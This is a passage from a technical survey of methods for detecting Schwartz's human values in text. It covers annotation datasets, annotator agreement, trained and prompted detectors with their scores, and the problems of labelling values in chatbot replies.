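Kiesel and colleagues warn that their US-based annotators may have misread the values implied in texts from other cultures. For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited people who had done research on values and were highly proficient in the language they annotated. The dataset contains 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The work took 66 annotators and 21 curators about a year.

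The coordinators of each language group picked articles that seemed likely to express values, because only about a third of ordinary texts do. The dataset therefore cannot show how common values are in the news as a whole.

The ValuesML annotators trained on flashcards that each showed a sentence and several candidate values, and that became harder over four levels. They then labeled the same political speech and compared results. In the main task, they highlighted any passage that expressed a value, usually up to a sentence long, and chose one or more of the 19 refined values for it. When several values seemed possible, they had to prefer the one the text expressed most directly over one a reader could only infer. This test is stricter than asking which values might justify an argument, and it yields fewer labels. Most ValuesML sentences have one value or none, while 94% of the arguments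 in the extended crowd dataset have at least two.

Two experts annotated 82% of the texts. If they highlighted the same passage and gave it the same labels, their annotation was added directly to the dataset. Otherwise, a curator consulted the guidelines and earlier decisions, then chose a label, adjusted the boundaries of the passage or discarded the annotation. In one disputed case, a sentence about getting more qualified drivers "behind the wheel to get kids to school" safely, one annotator chose the label "Universalism: concern" and the other chose societal security.

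The table shows agreement before the curators stepped in.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha, 10 basic values | Alpha, 19 refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| French | 6 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| English | 10 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| German | 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
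| All | 66 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

All groups had the same guide and training, but alpha was about twice as high in Greek as in German. Group size does not explain this, since the Dutch group was the smallest and had one of the lowest scores. Merging the 19 values into ten raised alpha by only 0.06, so most disagreements were between different basic values, such as universalism and security, rather than between two kinds of security.

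Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated alpha only for passages that two annotators had both highlighted, with at least half of the words in common. These figures therefore leave out cases where one annotator saw a value in a sentence and the other saw none. Agreement on whether a value is present at all could be lower.

### Attained and constrained values

ValuesML annotators also marked each value as attained, constrained or undecided. Scharfbillig and colleagues considered labelling values as positive or negative instead, but found in pilot tests that attainment was more informative.

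*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, used positive and negative labels. Its instructions explain that a sentence still expresses a value if it violates it. "I never went to church" expresses tradition with a negative stance, and "family comes first for her" expresses it with a positive one. But the instructions count a stance as positive either when the sentence supports the value or when it describes a situation in which the value is maintained. These can come apart, as in the following invented sentences:

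| Sentence | Value | Attained or constrained | Does the writer support the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our streets are safe again at last. | Societal security | Attained | Yes |
| Nobody feels safe on these streets any more. | Societal security | Constrained | Yes |
| Sadly, this village still clings to its old customs. | Tradition | Attained | No |
| Luckily, hardly anyone here keeps the old customs. | Tradition | Constrained | No |

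Under the Reddit instructions, the second sentence would probably get a negative label, although the writer clearly wants safety. ValuesML avoids this by recording only attainment, but the second and fourth sentences then both count as constrained, even though the second writer supports the value and the fourth opposes it. Annotators would have to record stance and attainment separately to find out what a text promotes.

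In ValuesML, most values appear more often as attained than as constrained, partly because annotators were instructed to prefer "attained" in ambiguous cases. Only security appears more often as constrained, probably because political texts often discuss threats.

### What expertise adds

Crowdworkers annotating 54 values and experts annotating 19 both reached an alpha of 0.49, but their tasks differed. The crowdworkers answered set questions about short arguments, while the experts had to find the relevant passages in whole articles, so the equal alphas do not show that expertise makes no difference.

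Milkova and Rudnev (2026) report a fairer comparison in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*. Crowdworkers and three experts judged whether posts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, expressed any value. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.44 among the crowdworkers and 0.53 among the experts. Scharfbillig and colleagues, citing an earlier paper on the same posts, *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media* (2023), put the usual gain from expertise at 0.10 to 0.11 in alpha. They call the gain modest, and their main reason for using experts is that experts' labels fit the theory better.

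Milkova and Rudnev's results support this to some extent. The crowd's majority labels had an F1 of only 0.65 against the experts' majority labels. The crowd tended to miss values in posts about politics, parental pride and the enjoyment of life, so the groups differed both in consistency and in what they counted as a value.

High agreement does not guarantee good labels either. When Milkova and Rudnev had ChatGPT label each post three times, the three runs agreed at 0.95, but their majority label matched the experts' labels no better than the crowd's did. People who train together could also agree because they learned the same mistake.

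### When both readings are reasonable

Annotators may still disagree however well they are trained. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it saw concern for equality, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from someone's appearance. Epstein and colleagues argue that both readings are valid, and that treating one as the truth hides real differences in how people understand a text.

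To measure these differences, they collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and selected about 5,200, deliberately including more posts with rare values. Then 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expressed each of the 19 refined values. Raters began with the broad groups and scored the narrower values only in groups they thought were present. Before starting, they practised on four posts with clear answers and took a four-post test, which excluded anyone who got fewer than two right.

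For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared two people's rankings of the 19 values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They compared individual raters' rankings with those of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in the same way.

| Individual rater compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
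| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The low correlation between two raters exaggerates their disagreement. If they each see one value in a post, but not the same one, the correlation is about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the average.

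The last row of the table is the best evidence that the disagreement is partly systematic. Each rater answered 25 extra questions about posts and values that people had disagreed on in a pilot study. Those answers helped to predict which values the same person would see in other posts, which they could not have done if people had disagreed at random. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held the value themselves also predicted whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

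However, a predictable difference can still be a mistake. Someone who thinks humility means being quiet will misapply the label in the same way every time, and the 25 questions could detect that too. The raters had far less training than the ValuesML experts, so some may have misunderstood the definitions. Adjusting the model to individuals improved the correlation by only 0.04, while training it on consensus ratings improved it by 0.13, so most of what the model learned was common to the raters.

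Readers disagreed most about humility and caring, where individual scores differed from the consensus by 1.6 points on average. The difference was smallest for personal security, at 0.4 points, though it would also be small if nearly everyone gave that value a zero. The disagreement about humility may be another reason detectors do so badly on it, since they are trained on labels that readers dispute.

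### The case for a single standard

Scharfbillig and colleagues agree that disagreement between annotators is not just error, but they settled on one set of labels because they wanted to compare languages. If Greek annotators labelled calls to protect refugees as universalism and German annotators labelled them as security, Greek and German newspapers would seem to express different values even if they printed the same articles. To prevent this, the project held weekly meetings about difficult cases, compared English translations of similar passages, and reviewed those with different labels. Comparing two chatbots raises the same problem, since a difference between them means little if different readers labelled their replies.

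A shared rule can also settle a dispute when both readings are reasonable. Under the ValuesML guidelines, the post about disabilities would probably count as concern for equality and not as humility, because it expresses humility less directly. Other researchers could choose a different rule, but everyone who uses this one can compare results.

Training may also reduce the influence of annotators' own values. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between their experts' personal values and the labels they chose, whereas Epstein and colleagues found links for eight values. But the ValuesML project had 66 annotators, compared with more than a thousand in Epstein and colleagues' study, so it was less likely to detect such links.

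The labels also show sensible patterns across political parties. When Scharfbillig and colleagues applied a classifier trained on ValuesML to party manifestos, conservative parties expressed tradition the most, ecological parties the protection of nature, and liberal parties self-direction. This is better evidence that averages over many sentences are accurate than that any single label is, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

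Holding annotators to a single standard hides their disagreements. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that their curators may have favoured consistent interpretations over legitimate variety. Soft labels can preserve this information by recording the share of judgements that support a value. If two out of three annotators see humility in a reply, for example, its label for humility is 0.67 instead of 1. Milkova and Rudnev trained their classifiers on soft labels from repeated ChatGPT judgements, and treated their experts' labels as an uncertain benchmark.

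A single standard is the better starting point for comparing chatbots, but researchers should also publish each annotator's labels. Others could then check whether one chatbot still expresses more humility than another when they count only labels from annotators who interpret humility narrowly.

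## Training or prompting a detector

Researchers can build a detector from a value list in two main ways. They can train a small model on texts that people have labelled, or they can describe the values to a large language model and ask which ones a text expresses. Trained detectors perform better when thousands of labelled texts of the right kind exist, but they can lose that advantage when the kind of text changes.

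### How a trained encoder labels a text

Most trained detectors are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model that converts text into numbers instead of writing a reply, and fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples. Common choices are BERT and two later models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Labelling a text takes four steps:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
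2. The encoder converts the tokens into a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole text.
3. For each value, a final layer multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns this sum z into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The detector assigns every value whose score reaches a threshold.

Here are some invented scores for the sentence "The council must repair the flood barrier before more families lose their homes", with a threshold of 0.18:

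| Value | Sum z | Score | Assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal security | 0.4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Personal security | −1.2 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Benevolence: caring | −1.9 | 0.13 | No |
| Humility | −5.0 | 0.01 | No |

The scores do not have to add up to 1, so a text can receive several values or none. During training, the penalty for each value is −log(score) if the annotators marked it and −log(1 − score) if they did not. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty.

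A threshold below 0.5 usually gives a better F1 for rare values. F1 is twice the number of texts correctly marked as containing the value, divided by the number that contain it plus the number marked. Marking one more text that has a probability s of containing the value adds 2s to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises if s is more than half the current F1. A detector with an F1 of 0.3 should therefore mark any text that scores above 0.15, provided its scores are accurate probabilities.

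In their study of context and model size, Yeste and Rosso used a threshold of 0.18 for all 19 values. They also tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on validation data, which are labelled texts held back for choosing settings. The best, 0.20, improved macro-F1 by less than 0.001.

Other detectors use a separate threshold for each value, which can make detection worse when a label is rare. In their work on higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso found that separate thresholds lowered the average F1 for openness to change and conservation from 0.42 to 0.38. Only about 8% of sentences express openness, so its threshold probably fitted noise in the validation data. A threshold that maximises F1 can also make a value appear more or less common than it is.

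### The first baselines

Kiesel and colleagues trained the first detectors for the 54 values in 2022. They fine-tuned BERT on 4,240 American arguments about 60 topics and tested it on 503 arguments about seven other topics, so memorizing the topics would not help. BERT achieved a macro-F1 of 0.25 on the 54 values and 0.34 on the 20 categories, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

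On average across the 54 values, 40% of the labels BERT assigned were correct, and it found 19% of the arguments that contained the value. It did far better on "Have good health", with an F1 of 0.81, and on personal security, the category that contains it, with 0.78. This may be because health has a fairly distinctive vocabulary. But the test set had only seven topics, so the score for a single value can also depend heavily on which topics were included.

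The rule that assigns every value to every text is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing, and its precision equals the value's prevalence p. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p):

| Prevalence | F1 from marking every text |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 |
| 8% | 0.15 |
| 18% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.75 |

No rule that ignores the text can be expected to do better than marking every text. If a rule marks a random share q of the texts, its precision is still the prevalence p and its recall is q. Its F1 is therefore about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q and is highest when every text is marked. At a prevalence of 8%, tossing a coin for each text gives an F1 of 0.14.

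In the American test set, each of the 54 values appeared in 8% of arguments on average, and each of the 20 categories in 18%. BERT's lead over the rule of marking everything was statistically significant on the 54 values. On the 20 categories, the lead was only 0.06 and was not significant (p = 0.12). BERT did better on the small sets of African, Chinese and Indian arguments, even without retraining. It scored between 0.37 and 0.41 on the 20 categories, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for marking everything.

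### The contests of 2023 and 2024

In the 2023 contest, ValueEval'23, 39 teams built detectors for the 20 categories using more than 9,000 arguments. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best F1 for any category was 0.87, for "Universalism: nature", and that three others exceeded 0.70. The best score for stimulation, hedonism, face and humility was only 0.39.

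The winning team, Adam Smith, scored 0.56 overall, compared with 0.42 for BERT. The team used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models so that some of their errors cancel out.

ValueEval'24 switched to the ValuesML sentences and the 19 refined values. Nine teams took part. The table shows selected results from *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024).

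| System | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierocles of Alexandria | Multilingual encoder with the two previous sentences and their values | 0.39 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | Ensembles of encoders, original languages | 0.35 |
| Three other teams | Encoders, English translations | 0.28 each |
| Eric Fromm | GPT-4o with a prompt, at most one value per sentence | 0.25 |
| BERT baseline | Fine-tuned on the new data | 0.24 |
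| Adam Smith | The 2023 winner without retraining | 0.20 |
| Random baseline | Random scores | 0.06 |

The winning score fell from 0.56 in 2023 to 0.39 in 2024, but this does not mean that detectors got worse, because values are rarer in the 2024 data. Marking every value as present in every text scored 0.26 on the 2023 categories. In the 2024 data, the average value appears in only 3% of sentences, so the same rule would score about 0.06.

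The result for Adam Smith is more worrying. The detector easily beat BERT in 2023, but on the new data it lost to a BERT model trained for the task and to GPT-4o with no training examples. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that value detectors are not yet robust across genres. Part of the drop may come from the new annotation rules, since a detector trained on the old definitions would make mistakes even on familiar kinds of text.

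GPT-4o also did better than the winner on humility, with an F1 of 0.15 compared with 0.00. Only 0.2% of the sentences express humility, so the trained models had few examples to learn from, while GPT-4o could rely on the description in its prompt.

A second task was to decide whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. The best F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for BERT and 0.52 for random guessing. However, this task used only the values that annotators had already found in each sentence. A detector that has to find the values first will make errors both in finding them and in deciding whether they are attained or constrained.

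### Context, model size and definitions

Later studies have tried to identify which changes improve a detector. Contest entries differ in many ways at once, so Yeste and Rosso changed one thing at a time on the 2024 data, in English translation. They compared two sizes of DeBERTa, trained on 44,758 sentences, with three large language models that received only a prompt. Every model labelled the same sentences, with or without the surrounding document.

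They also wrote 58 short notes containing definitions, annotation rules and contrasts between similar values. For each input, a search program found the two notes closest in meaning and added them to the text.

| Model (parameters) | Sentence | Sentence and notes | Document | Document and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (184 million) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
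| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Providing the full document improved the trained encoders' scores but lowered the prompted models' scores. Values that depend on the situation gained most. For the smaller DeBERTa, F1 rose by 0.10 for hedonism and by 0.09 for both face and tradition. A sentence that only names an event often doesn't show why the event matters, but the rest of the article may. However, adding only two sentences on either side lowered the larger DeBERTa's score from 0.242 to 0.207.

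The notes helped every model, by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the relevant notes with random ones from the same collection. With full documents, random notes raised the smaller DeBERTa's score by 0.027, and choosing relevant notes added only 0.003 more. For Gemma, random notes added 0.001 and relevant ones a further 0.020. DeBERTa saw the same 58 notes repeatedly during training and could learn the value list from them. Gemma had no such training, and its prompt already contained all the definitions, so it benefited only when the notes were relevant to the sentence.

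Notes can also introduce errors. In one article, a minister argued that maintaining living standards required immigration. DeBERTa first labelled the sentence as caring, then correctly as societal security when given the full article and notes about security. In another sentence from the same article, a commissioner said that irregular arrivals must be handled better. The correct label was conformity to rules, but with the notes DeBERTa wrongly added societal security. Among sentences whose labels changed when Yeste and Rosso added notes, 23% became fully correct and 20% stopped being fully correct.

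Larger models did not reliably do better. The smaller DeBERTa beat the larger one in every condition, and it beat a prompted model more than 600 times its size. The comparison with the prompted model does not show that size is unimportant, because the encoders had trained on sentences from the same collection and the prompted models had not. The three large models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

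All of these scores are below the 0.39 that won the 2024 contest on the same test sentences. The two best contest teams used the original languages, while the best teams using English translations scored 0.28. Machine translation may therefore remove some of the cues, although the winning model was also much larger than DeBERTa and used the predicted values of earlier sentences.

### The higher-order groups and the circle

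Schwartz's theory might also help a detector, because it describes how the values relate to each other. Yeste and Rosso first checked whether a model could detect the broad groups. The average F1 was 0.51 for self-transcendence and self-enhancement, 0.42 for openness to change and conservation, and 0.58 for the broader pair of growth and self-protection.

They then used the groups as gates, allowing a value only when its group was detected. Gating lowered the best F1 score in seven of the eight groups they tested. For example, it fell from 0.286 to 0.271 for the values in the growth group and from 0.321 to 0.306 for those in the self-protection group.

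A different gate first removed sentences that seemed to express no value. On the full test set, F1 for growth and self-protection was 0.58 with or without this gate. On validation data, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the higher score covered only the sentences that had passed the gate. Each value is less rare among those sentences, so a high F1 is easier to reach.

Ensembles gave more dependable gains. Averaging the scores of several encoders raised F1 from 0.286 to 0.303 for the growth values and from 0.321 to 0.342 for the self-protection values. Adding a language model to the self-protection ensemble raised its F1 to 0.353, although language models with under ten billion parameters, when used alone, did worse than the encoders.

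Tuning the thresholds also helped in most cases, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, tuning raised F1 for social and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57, but in the detailed results, tuning the basic model raised it only to 0.43. The models that reached 0.57 also received extra information, such as the names of people and organisations in the sentence or scores from lists of emotional words.

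Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested a less strict way to use the theory, based on Schwartz's circle of values. They spaced the 19 values evenly around the circle and measured the distance between each pair. They first trained a model with larger penalties for predicting values farther from the correct ones. Macro-F1 rose from 0.293 to 0.296, which was not statistically significant, and a circle with the values in random order reached 0.295.

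They also tried using the circle after training, with a decoder that compares whole sets of labels instead of checking each score against its threshold separately, as detectors normally do. For each set, the decoder adds up how far each value's score is above its threshold, adds a small bonus for neighbouring values, and subtracts 0.2 for each pair on opposite sides of the circle.

Suppose a sentence clearly expresses power through dominance, and concern for equality scores 0.32 with a threshold of 0.30. The decoder measures the margin between the score and the threshold in log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)), which gives about 0.09. This is less than the penalty of 0.2, so the decoder drops concern for equality. With a score of 0.40, the margin would be 0.44 and the decoder would keep both values.

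The decoder changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. The labels then fitted the circle better, but only when the values were in Schwartz's order rather than a random one. Macro-F1 stayed practically the same, at 0.294, but Yeste and Rosso had chosen the decoder's settings partly to keep F1 from falling.

A better fit to the circle is a doubtful advantage for measuring values in text. A text about a conflict between freedom and tradition contains both values, and removing one would hide the conflict. Researchers also could not use the labels to test whether texts follow the circle, because the decoder would have pushed the labels towards it.

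### What a prompt contains

A prompt replaces training with instructions. The one that Yeste and Rosso used has the following parts:

- **The task:** identify which of Schwartz's values are present in a target sentence.
- **The value list:** 19 names with one-line definitions, such as "Preservation of the natural environment" for "Universalism: nature".
- **The answer format:** a list of value names separated by commas, or "NONE", with no other text.
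- **Optional notes:** the two notes that the search program found.
- **The text:** the target sentence, sometimes with its surrounding sentences or the whole document.

A fixed answer format lets a program read the results. Fewer than 0.2% of Gemma's answers were unreadable, and the other two models had even fewer, so formatting does not explain their low scores.

Researchers can also prompt a model about one value at a time. *Eric Fromm at Touché* (Mishra and Morren, 2024) describes a prompt that defines one value and asks the model to answer 1 if the text relates to it and 0 if not. A longer version adds three sentences that express the value and three that do not. The negative examples include sentences about a neighbouring value and an opposing one, to show the model where the boundaries are. This method is slow because each text needs 19 prompts, one per value. GPT-3.5 took three to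 four hours per value on the test set.

Mishra and Morren's results show that a balanced test can be misleading. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.63 on validation sets in which about half the sentences expressed the target value, but 0.23 on the real test set. They suspect that the two sets differed in their values and vocabulary, and the run for one value was also incomplete. But a lower prevalence of the target value can cause a large drop on its own.

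A detector might find 70% of the texts that contain a value and wrongly mark 10% of the others. If half the texts contain the value, its precision is 0.88 and its F1 is 0.78. If 3% contain it, precision falls to 0.18 and F1 to 0.28 because most of the texts it marks are false alarms, even though it is just as good at telling the texts apart.

### Prompts compared with training

On the 2024 sentences, fine-tuned encoders usually beat prompted models. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 0.243, compared with 0.293 for DeBERTa. Describing the circle in the prompt lowered Qwen's score slightly, to 0.240, and raised the average number of values it assigned per sentence from 1.07 to 1.50. The annotators assigned an average of 0.58.

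The result is different for the 2023 arguments. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches and then combined them. The token counts in the table show how much text the online model processed for each argument.

| Detector | Macro-F1, 20 categories | Tokens per argument |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.42 | None |
| Adam Smith ensemble | 0.56 | None |
| GPT-4o, all categories in one prompt | 0.52 | 2,400 |
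| GPT-4o, one category at a time | 0.54 | 3,000 |
| GPT-4o, one at a time with reasoning | 0.58 | 3,600 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion), trained with explanations | 0.57 | None |
| EAVIT with GPT-4o | 0.69 | 450 |

When prompted about one category at a time, the models gave a yes answer more than 60% of the time, although an average category applies to fewer than a fifth of the arguments. Prompting for reasoning first reduced the share of yes answers to 40%, still far too high.

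EAVIT uses a small model for the easy decisions and a large one for the rest. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to name the values in an argument and explain each choice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations for the training data, along with about 8,000 extra examples, many of them for rare values.

The trained model then labels each argument five times, with some randomness. EAVIT accepts values that appear in all five answers and rejects those that appear in none. It sends values that appear one to four times to GPT-4o, with their definitions. On average, only 3.3 of the 20 categories need this second check, so the prompt is short.

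The second step raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.69, which suggests that the two models make different mistakes. GPT-4o checks only the values that Llama 2 names some of the time, so it cannot recover a value that Llama 2 never names or reject one that Llama 2 names every time. Zhu and colleagues tested EAVIT on arguments and short descriptions of social situations, so its score does not show how it would do on the 2024 sentences.

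Several differences could explain why prompting did relatively well on the arguments. The 2023 training set had about 5,400 arguments, while the 2024 set had eight times as many sentences, which gives encoders more to learn from. Values are also rarer in the sentences, so a model that assigns values too readily loses more precision. The experts who labelled the sentences had to choose the value expressed most directly. A trained encoder can learn this rule from examples, but a prompt with one-line definitions does not include it.

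### Which values models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* examines which values models choose when they are wrong, information that an overall score leaves out. It uses 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. The prompt named the ten values without defining them and asked the models to rank the three that fit best.

Across 20 models, the first choice was correct for 68.3% of the texts, and the correct value was among the first three for 89.2%. Random guessing would give 10% and 30%. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, got 85.9% right on the first choice.

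About half of the mistakes (50.9%) were between neighbours on the circle. If each model had made the same number of mistakes with the same preferences for certain labels, but otherwise at random, the figure would have been 24.4%. Several mistakes went mainly in one direction:

| Correct value | Value chosen instead | How often | Reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
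| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Models often labelled a demand for fair treatment of everyone as kindness towards particular people. They also tended to label following a rule as the safety that the rule provides, and keeping up a custom as obedience. These errors affected universalism most. The models found only 47.5% of the texts about it, although 83.3% of their universalism labels were correct.

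The models differed a great deal in the mistakes they made. One version of Qwen labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 made most of the common mistakes far less often. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so researchers cannot assume that a new version of a detector will make the same mistakes as the old one.

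These errors skew the totals when researchers add up the labels. The models' combined results overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Labeling universalism as benevolence leaves the total for self-transcendence unchanged, but more than half of all mistakes put a value in the wrong higher-order group.

The accuracy figures come from unusually clear texts. Two language models labelled a much larger collection, and the test kept only the texts on which they agreed, using their labels as the reference. Individual human judgements matched these labels 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma 4's did. Gemma 4 may share the labelling models' tendencies, so its higher agreement does not show that it identifies values better than people do. The test also asked for only one main value, which is easier than deciding how many values a text expresses,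 if any.

### Choosing a detector

If thousands of labelled texts of the same kind already exist, a fine-tuned encoder is a good default. It takes little compute to run, and researchers can keep the same version for years. Based on the 2024 data, its input should include the surrounding document and the value definitions, and an ensemble is worth trying before a more elaborate design. Yeste and Rosso also recommend starting with an encoder, but their results come from news and party manifestos.

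If no suitable labels exist, a strong prompted model is the better starting point. Adam Smith's fall from 0.56 to 0.20 is a good reason to test a detector trained on arguments before using it on other kinds of text. The prompt should contain full definitions and rules for the boundaries that models get wrong, such as the one between universalism and benevolence. If the prompted model is too expensive to run on the whole collection, combining it with a smaller model, as EAVIT does, can reduce the cost, but training the smaller model requires labelled texts.

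Trained and prompted detectors both need to be tested on hand-labelled texts from the collection under study, with each value as rare as it is in that collection. Measuring recall for rare values requires a large test set. A value present in 3% of texts appears in about 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen texts. If the detector finds 15 of those 30, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. Precision is easier to measure, because annotators can check a random sample of the texts the detector marked.

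Researchers should compare the F1 for each value with 2p / (1 + p) and check which values the detector confuses. If it often labels universalism as benevolence, they could merge the two and report only self-transcendence. If it finds almost no humility, they should omit that value from the results, because a low count would reflect the detector's errors more than the content of the texts.

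## Moving the labels to chatbot replies

People who write arguments or party manifestos choose their own topics, but a chatbot answers a request, so the user has already chosen the topic and often the values at stake. The reply may also echo the user's concerns, refuse to help, or add a warning the user didn't ask for. Annotation rules written for arguments and news do not cover these cases.

*VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use Schwartz labels in dialogue systems. Crowdworkers read one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations and answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated" for one of the ten values at a time. The researchers coded these answers as +1, −1 and 0. Agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.48), so they kept only the labels on which at least three of four workers agreed.

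A model trained on these labels then rewarded a chatbot for writing lines whose values matched its assigned persona. The reward slightly raised the share of test cases in which the chatbot picked the right next line, from 20.2% to 21.0% with the original personas and from 15.8% to 18.8% with reworded ones.

Qiu and colleagues used values to control a chatbot. Their labels are less suited to describing the values a chatbot already expresses, because they apply to isolated sentences with no question before them, such as "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed".

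### How the question shapes the reply

*Value FULCRA*, the first large set of chatbot replies with Schwartz labels, includes a worked example for its annotators. A parent asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone, and the chatbot explains how to install an app. The reply mentions no value, but it is labeled as supporting family security and opposing independence, freedom of action and privacy. Almost the same instructions would threaten nobody's privacy if the user wanted to find their own lost phone. The annotators therefore read the question as context but label only the reply.

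Another option is to hide the question from the labeler. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, had GPT-4o score replies from their text alone. This keeps the labeler from scoring the user's words, but a short reply may make no sense without the question. That was probably less of a problem in their study, because they asked chatbots what the people in a dilemma should do and why, and an answer with reasons usually restates the dilemma.

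In the same study, the values in a reply depended heavily on the request. The researchers gave ten chatbots many dilemmas, such as whether a government should monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. For each dilemma, they asked for a neutral opinion and for advice in the role of someone on each side of the dispute. They then scored the replies on ten values. In 93 of the 100 combinations of chatbot and value, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lower in the neutral version, and lowest when the role opposed it. Labelling a reply without considering the assigned role would credit the chatbot with values that the user requested.

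Even a short instruction can have a large effect on the values detected in a model's replies. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. Their detector found self-direction in 37% of the responses when they asked only for a short response, and in 84% when they asked for one that aligned with self-direction.

Some of that increase may come from replies that merely repeat the value's name. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) guards against this by instructing the rating model to rate only the concrete recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning, and never to raise the score just because a reply names the value. Under this rule, a reply that said "to honour your self-direction, do what your parents have decided" would score low on self-direction.

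### Keeping the speakers apart

A label on a conversation is useful only if it is clear whose values it describes. Yun, Su and Wang predicted people's questionnaire answers from their chats, so they wanted the user's values. A profile of the assistant should take its labels only from the assistant's turns and use the user's turns as context.

To see what their model added to a dialogue, Abbo and Belpaeme compared the values before and after its reply. The "before" text was the last two turns of the original dialogue, and the "after" text was the last of these turns plus the reply. Both texts included that turn, so the comparison did not fully separate the reply from the dialogue before it.

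With the plain request for a short response, the detector found self-direction in 62% of the "after" texts if it had found it before, and in 25% if it had not. The model's reply may have expressed the value because the earlier text did. The detector could also have found the value twice in the same turn, even if the reply did not express it. Labelling the reply on its own would distinguish the two explanations.

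Their scoring method is still useful. It sorts each case by whether the value was gained, retained, lost or absent throughout. If annotators label the question and the reply separately, a "gained" value is one the assistant introduced, and a "retained" value is one the user had already raised. Gained values are better evidence about the assistant, although some questions practically require a value they do not mention. For example, almost any sensible answer to a question about a gas leak will express concern for safety.

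The assistant's turn can also contain other people's values. "You clearly care about your independence" describes the user, and "Critics say the law threatens public order" reports a third party's view. A cover letter drafted for a job applicant may express a lot of ambition, but it is written in the applicant's voice. Annotators could leave drafted text out or label it separately from advice.

When the detector is a chatbot, its own preferences may also cause confusion. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* therefore specifies that the label refers to the value expressed in the situation, regardless of what the labelling model prefers.

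Researchers also have to decide how much text each label covers. Arguments are short, but a chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs, which gives it more chances to express a value. Suppose each sentence independently has a 3% chance of expressing tradition. A five-sentence reply then has a 14% chance of expressing it at least once, and a 20-sentence reply has a 46% chance. Labeling whole replies would therefore make a wordy assistant appear far more traditional than a brief one, even if their sentences were equally likely to express tradition.

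Labelling each sentence and reporting the rate per sentence removes this effect, but it can separate a recommendation from its reason. It also gives a long list of minor tips more weight than the one sentence that answers the question. For advice, labelling the whole reply and comparing replies of similar length is a reasonable compromise.

### Presence and stance

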